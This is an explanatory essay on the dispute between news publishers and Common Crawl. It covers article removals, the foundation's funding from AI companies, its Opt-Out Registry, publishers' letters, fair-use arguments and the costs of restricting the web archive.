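On the day Reisner's article came out, the Dutch anti-piracy group BREIN announced that, at its request, Common Crawl was removing more than two million Dutch news articles. Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* reports that the removal was under way, while Creative Industries News' *Common Crawl removes over two million news articles from its database* reports that it had already happened. Neither explains whether Common Crawl was deleting the articles or hiding them, but Skrenta's reply, published the same day, suggests that it was hiding them.

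The News Media Alliance complained in April 2026 that Common Crawl still hadn't removed old articles from the Alliance's members, some of whom had asked more than two and a half years earlier. Common Crawl doesn't appear to have announced any deletion from its WARC files since Reisner's investigation, and no outsider seems to have published a new check of the files.

The Dutch claim would be a good one to check. Somebody with a copy of the URL index from before BREIN's request could pick a few hundred of the articles at random and download the records from the locations listed there. If the text is still there, Common Crawl has only hidden it. If it isn't, the file's modification date should be recent, and searching the rewritten crawl would show whether the articles had been removed or just moved.

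## Is Common Crawl responsible for how AI companies use its archive?

Common Crawl can't control what companies do with its archive once they download it, but it has more responsibility than Skrenta admits. It chose to copy the articles and give them away, it knows that AI developers train on them, and since 2023 it has accepted money from some of those developers. No court appears to have considered whether it is also legally liable, and the answer depends largely on fair use.

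### How much of its money comes from AI companies?

Common Crawl received very little money from AI companies until 2023. Card reviewed Common Crawl's tax filings in *Financing Common Crawl* and found about $4 million from Elbaz's foundation up to 2022, $155,000 from Microsoft, and no other funding. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $250,000 in 2023 and again in 2024.

Skrenta described the AI companies' donations as "a small fraction of our overall operating needs". The News Media Alliance says that donors tied to generative AI companies or data brokers gave over 60% of the money donated to Common Crawl in 2024. The two claims are not directly comparable, because the Alliance's figure is a share of total donations rather than of operating needs.

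American private foundations report both totals, and name their larger donors, in a yearly tax return called Form 990-PF. The 2023 figures below come from Common Crawl's return for that year. The 2024 figures come from the next year's return, as published by Siviq, a website with data on nonprofits. The last two rows were calculated by dividing these figures.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All donations | $1,297,751 | $1,467,543 |
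| All expenses | $600,149 | $1,326,638 |
| From the Elbaz Family Foundation | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| From OpenAI and Anthropic together | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic as a share of donations | 39% | 34% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic as a share of expenses | 83% | 38% |

It's hard to call any of these percentages a small fraction. In both years the two companies together gave exactly as much as Elbaz's foundation, which Common Crawl still calls its primary funder. Common Crawl also grew quickly after the new money arrived. Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation* lists its 2022 expenses as $170,140, and it spent nearly eight times as much in 2024.

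Skrenta may have been counting costs that don't appear in the tax return. Common Crawl belongs to Amazon's Open Data Sponsorship Program, according to *Common Crawl Foundation*, a profile by the web archivists' consortium IIPC. The foundation spent only $68,728 on web hosting in 2024, which is surely far below the commercial price of storing more than 10 petabytes and serving them worldwide. If Amazon's help counts toward the operating needs, OpenAI and Anthropic cover a smaller share of them. But Amazon also develops AI models, so the share covered by AI companies as a whole would be larger. Skrenta may also have meant 2025, when the foundation was probably spending more.

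The Alliance's 60%, on the other hand, is probably too high. It relies on a $250,000 gift from a donor listed on the return as the "Schmidt Foundation", with a San Francisco address and no further details. The Alliance describes this foundation as sponsored by "the Google founder", presumably meaning Eric Schmidt, who was Google's chief executive but not a founder. With that gift, OpenAI, Anthropic and Schmidt account for 51% of donations, and Microsoft, Hugging Face and some smaller technology companies bring the total to about 60%. Without it, all the other donors except Elbaz add up to less than half. It is debatable whether a former Google executive's charity counts as AI industry money, so a third is the safer figure.

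None of this shows that the donors got anything in return. Skrenta says no donor has "any control over what we collect, publish, or remove", and nobody has published evidence that one does. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the archive three years before its first recorded gift. Common Crawl had $1.33 million in the bank at the start of 2024, partly thanks to the two AI companies' 2023 gifts, so it could have got through that year without more money from either. Still, it is a small foundation that gets a third of its donations from these two companies, so it has a good reason not to ask them awkward questions.

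### Is the archive just "dusty bookshelves"?

Skrenta believes AI systems should be allowed to read whatever people can read. Publishers that object to having their articles online, he told Reisner, should never have posted them. He compared the archive to "dusty bookshelves" and said it wasn't Common Crawl's job to police its users.

Skrenta counts "tens of thousands" of papers and public-interest projects that use the archive, and he's right that many of them have nothing to do with chatbots. Researchers use it to study misinformation, languages and public health. Common Crawl had claimed only 10,000 papers seven weeks earlier, but either number would be impressive for a foundation this small. We also don't usually hold a library responsible for what its readers write.

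Unlike a library, which buys its books and lends them out, Common Crawl makes its own copies and lets anyone keep the whole collection. Skrenta's point about reading is an argument for letting AI companies use the articles, but it doesn't explain why Common Crawl should be allowed to give them copies.

Reisner reported that Common Crawl had co-written papers on training data and was hosting a dataset for Nvidia. That is fairly weak evidence that it is more than a passive archive, since scientific archives often work with their biggest users. Common Crawl's own advertising is more awkward for Skrenta. Shortly before Reisner's article came out, Common Crawl published a blog post subtitled "Why Your Content Needs to Exist in AI Training Data". It had warned website owners in an earlier post that blocking CCBot could keep them out of AI search, and in 2026 it released a free guide to checking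 whether AI systems can reach a site. This may be good advice for a shop or a software company, but an organisation that encourages websites to get into AI training data can't easily say that AI training has nothing to do with it.

In a report for the Mozilla Foundation, Baack proposed that Common Crawl could require AI developers to say when they have used its data. Newspapers would then know whom to ask for payment, though the rule wouldn't stop developers from training on their articles. It might have helped with the developers in Baack's survey who disclosed nothing about their training data.

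Skrenta rejected the idea on the same grounds, that policing users isn't Common Crawl's job. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because many developers get the text second-hand and Common Crawl often wouldn't know that somebody had broken it. But a large company's lawyers generally want it to follow the terms attached to its data, even if nobody is checking. Common Crawl also sets some rules already. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says that it applies "as few restrictions as possible", with terms meant mainly to prevent abusive or illegal use. Adding one sentence about attribution would take almost no effort.

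### What does the Opt-Out Registry do?

On 17 September 2025, Common Crawl launched the Opt-Out Registry, a public list of websites whose owners have sent it legal requests to be excluded. Common Crawl (2025) explained that many "downstream users" didn't know about these requests and that it wanted to alert them. By June 2026 the list included the BBC, the Financial Times and Reuters, as Tobitt reports, plus more than 900 news websites in a single entry from the Alliance.

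A developer could use the registry to drop every page from a listed site before training. This would work on both old and new crawls without requiring Common Crawl to edit any WARC files. It would miss copies of the same articles on other websites, but it would still take less work than any other available fix.

Common Crawl doesn't ask users to exclude content from the sites in its opt-out registry. According to the Alliance, the registry is one of 27 items at the bottom of the homepage, and nothing there tells users to exclude the listed sites' content. Common Crawl says only that the owners "have specifically requested to be excluded from our crawls". A developer could easily take this to mean that the sites are no longer in the data, when their old articles are still there.

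Even so, the registry could matter in court, because a developer that has seen a newspaper on the list will struggle to claim it didn't know the newspaper objected.

It's unclear whether the September announcement is still current. A second copy, on Common Crawl's blog site, is marked obsolete but doesn't link to a replacement. That copy also has a correction about an unrelated dataset, so the obsolete label may be a mistake. But in a June 2026 quarterly update, *Common Crawl Foundation*, Skrenta (2026) wrote that the foundation was continuing to "refine and develop" the registry.

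### The letters of April and June 2026

The Alliance wrote to Skrenta on 29 April 2026, asking Common Crawl to remove publishers' articles promptly on request and to state publicly that it doesn't own the pages in its archive and can't authorise anyone to use them. It also asked for new terms of use that prohibit AI uses, and for the registry to include a warning that such uses break those terms, along with contact details for publishers that sell licences. The Alliance attached a long list of websites to add to the registry.

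Most of this is reasonable, and the contact details would be useful to both sides. The ban goes much further because, as the Alliance words it, Common Crawl would prohibit the use of its whole "repository for AI purposes". That would cover pages from millions of websites whose owners have never complained, and it would apply even to university research on language models. The Alliance's chief executive, Danielle Coffey, seemed to want something different when she asked Common Crawl, in News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, to tell users that the content isn't authorised for "commercial use". A student could train a small model without violating a restriction on commercial use, but the ban on AI use would prohibit it.

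One of the Alliance's arguments is based on the indemnity clause in Common Crawl's terms of use. Under this clause, users of the archive promise to cover Common Crawl's losses if it gets into legal trouble over their AI systems. The clause specifically mentions training models and infringing copyright. The Alliance says that Common Crawl is tacitly admitting that such uses are unlawful, and even inviting them. PPC Land (2026) adds that the clause transfers the legal risk to users when Common Crawl could have reduced it through its own policies.

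The indemnity clause shows that Common Crawl expected developers to train on the archive and copyright owners to object. It isn't an admission of wrongdoing, because lawyers write indemnities to cover claims that might be made, including bad ones.

Digital Content Next, whose members include the Associated Press, Bloomberg and NPR according to Search Engine Land, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter through its lawyer in June. The group told Common Crawl to stop "scraping, retaining, or sharing" its members' protected content and to remove what it already had. It said Common Crawl should have asked before copying anything, because "copyright law is not an opt-out regime".

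Skrenta declined to comment on that letter. Common Crawl seems to have done what the Alliance asked about its list, since the registry has 900 websites, but there's no sign that it accepted the other requests. None of the dozens of posts on its blog between the Alliance's letter and November 2026 announces a reply or new terms of use. According to one post, Common Crawl has made its April crawl available to developers on Hugging Face as well as Amazon. No publisher appears to have sued Common Crawl by December 2026.

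### How strong are the publishers' legal claims?

Digital Content Next is right that American law requires permission to copy a whole article unless an exception applies, even if the owner hasn't objected. Common Crawl therefore needs an exception, and the obvious one is fair use. Skrenta put "fair use" in the title of the reply to Reisner but never argued for it in the text.

To decide whether a use is fair, judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the work's market. Common Crawl has a decent case on the first factor, because it is a nonprofit that charges nothing and supports a lot of research. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan millions of whole books to make them searchable, relying on the fact that Google showed readers only short snippets. In 2024 the same court ruled against the Internet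 Archive, another nonprofit, for scanning books and lending out the scans for free. The Internet Archive had tried to lend no more scans of a book at a time than there were printed copies to match, whereas Common Crawl sets no limit on copies.

Common Crawl's best defense is that people read books on the Internet Archive, but hardly anyone reads the news in a WARC file. This defense would have been very strong in 2015, but publishers now have a market for training data, which a free archive could undercut.

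The publishers also accuse Common Crawl of helping others to infringe. Digital Content Next says it shares its datasets with AI companies knowing that they reproduce the protected content. This claim holds only if the AI companies are infringing. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled, in separate cases against Anthropic and Meta, that training on books was fair use, though the judge in Meta's case said the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments, so others might do better. If the view that training is fair use prevails, this claim would mostly fail, but Common Crawl would still have to defend its own copying.

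Common Crawl could point to the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on video recorders, which protected their manufacturer because the recorders had plenty of lawful uses. The protection is weaker for anyone who promotes the unlawful use, which is presumably why Digital Content Next complains that Common Crawl is "actively marketing" its datasets to AI companies.

A publisher could claim misrepresentation even if all the copying were legal, because the claim concerns what Common Crawl told publishers. Digital Content Next says that Common Crawl sometimes confirmed that it was complying with publishers' instructions, then said after long delays that the cost of solving technical problems prevented it. If so, Common Crawl has given yet another explanation for the failed removals. It can answer that it never claimed to have finished them. A publisher would also have to show that it relied on the false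 statement and lost something as a result. The most plausible loss is time to sue, because American copyright law generally gives owners three years, and a newspaper that thought its articles were being deleted had little reason to hurry.

PPC Land sees another obstacle in a case that Raw Story, a news site, lost against OpenAI in November 2024. The court found that Raw Story couldn't sue just because its articles were in a training dataset, without proof of a specific harm. But that case was about removing copyright information from articles, a separate offence under the DMCA, so the ruling is much less of a problem for a publisher that sues over the copying itself.

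### Should crawlers have to ask first?

Common Crawl's long-term answer is to make opting out work better. Skrenta said in his June update that Common Crawl takes part in AIPREF, a project at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, to develop a common way for websites to state how AI systems may use their content. A newspaper could then allow search engines while refusing AI training. Robots.txt handles this badly because site owners can set rules only by crawler, not by purpose.

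Open Future's *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026) warns that opt-out systems are multiplying without a shared vocabulary. IETF's *Machine Readability* (2026), a draft that appears to come from a Common Crawl engineer, points out that a program can open a file of legal terms without being able to determine what the terms permit.

But as Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* notes, better signals would still require publishers to opt out, and the publishers reject that model. Better signals would also do nothing about the articles Common Crawl already has. The same article cites a survey in which 79 of 100 news sites blocked at least one AI training crawler, so most publishers have already made their wishes clear.

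The publishers' principle is weaker in Europe, where copyright is partly an opt-out system. EU law allows commercial text and data mining of material the miner can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved the right. But permission to copy articles for analysis doesn't obviously include permission to share them with everyone else.

### What would it cost to close the archive?

If publishers get everything they want, people who don't train AI models will also lose out, and this has already started. In 2026 news publishers blocked the Internet Archive, whose Wayback Machine lets anyone look up old versions of web pages, because they feared that AI companies would collect their articles from it. Historians use those pages, as do reporters checking whether a newspaper has quietly changed a story. Parts of that record will now have permanent gaps.

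Deleting the Times from Common Crawl today would mainly affect newcomers and universities, the people Elbaz founded it for. The AI companies would probably be affected least, because those that downloaded the old crawls still have them and the biggest now collect pages themselves. PPC Land cites July 2025 figures showing that Anthropic's crawlers fetched 38,000 pages for every visitor the company sent back to a website.

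That is a good argument against destroying the archive, but a weaker one for giving every file to anyone who wants it. Common Crawl could remove the news articles from its public downloads and give them to researchers who apply and explain why they need them. It would still have to rewrite many files, and the application would deter some students. Common Crawl would also have to decide who counts as a researcher, and Skrenta doesn't want to do that kind of policing.
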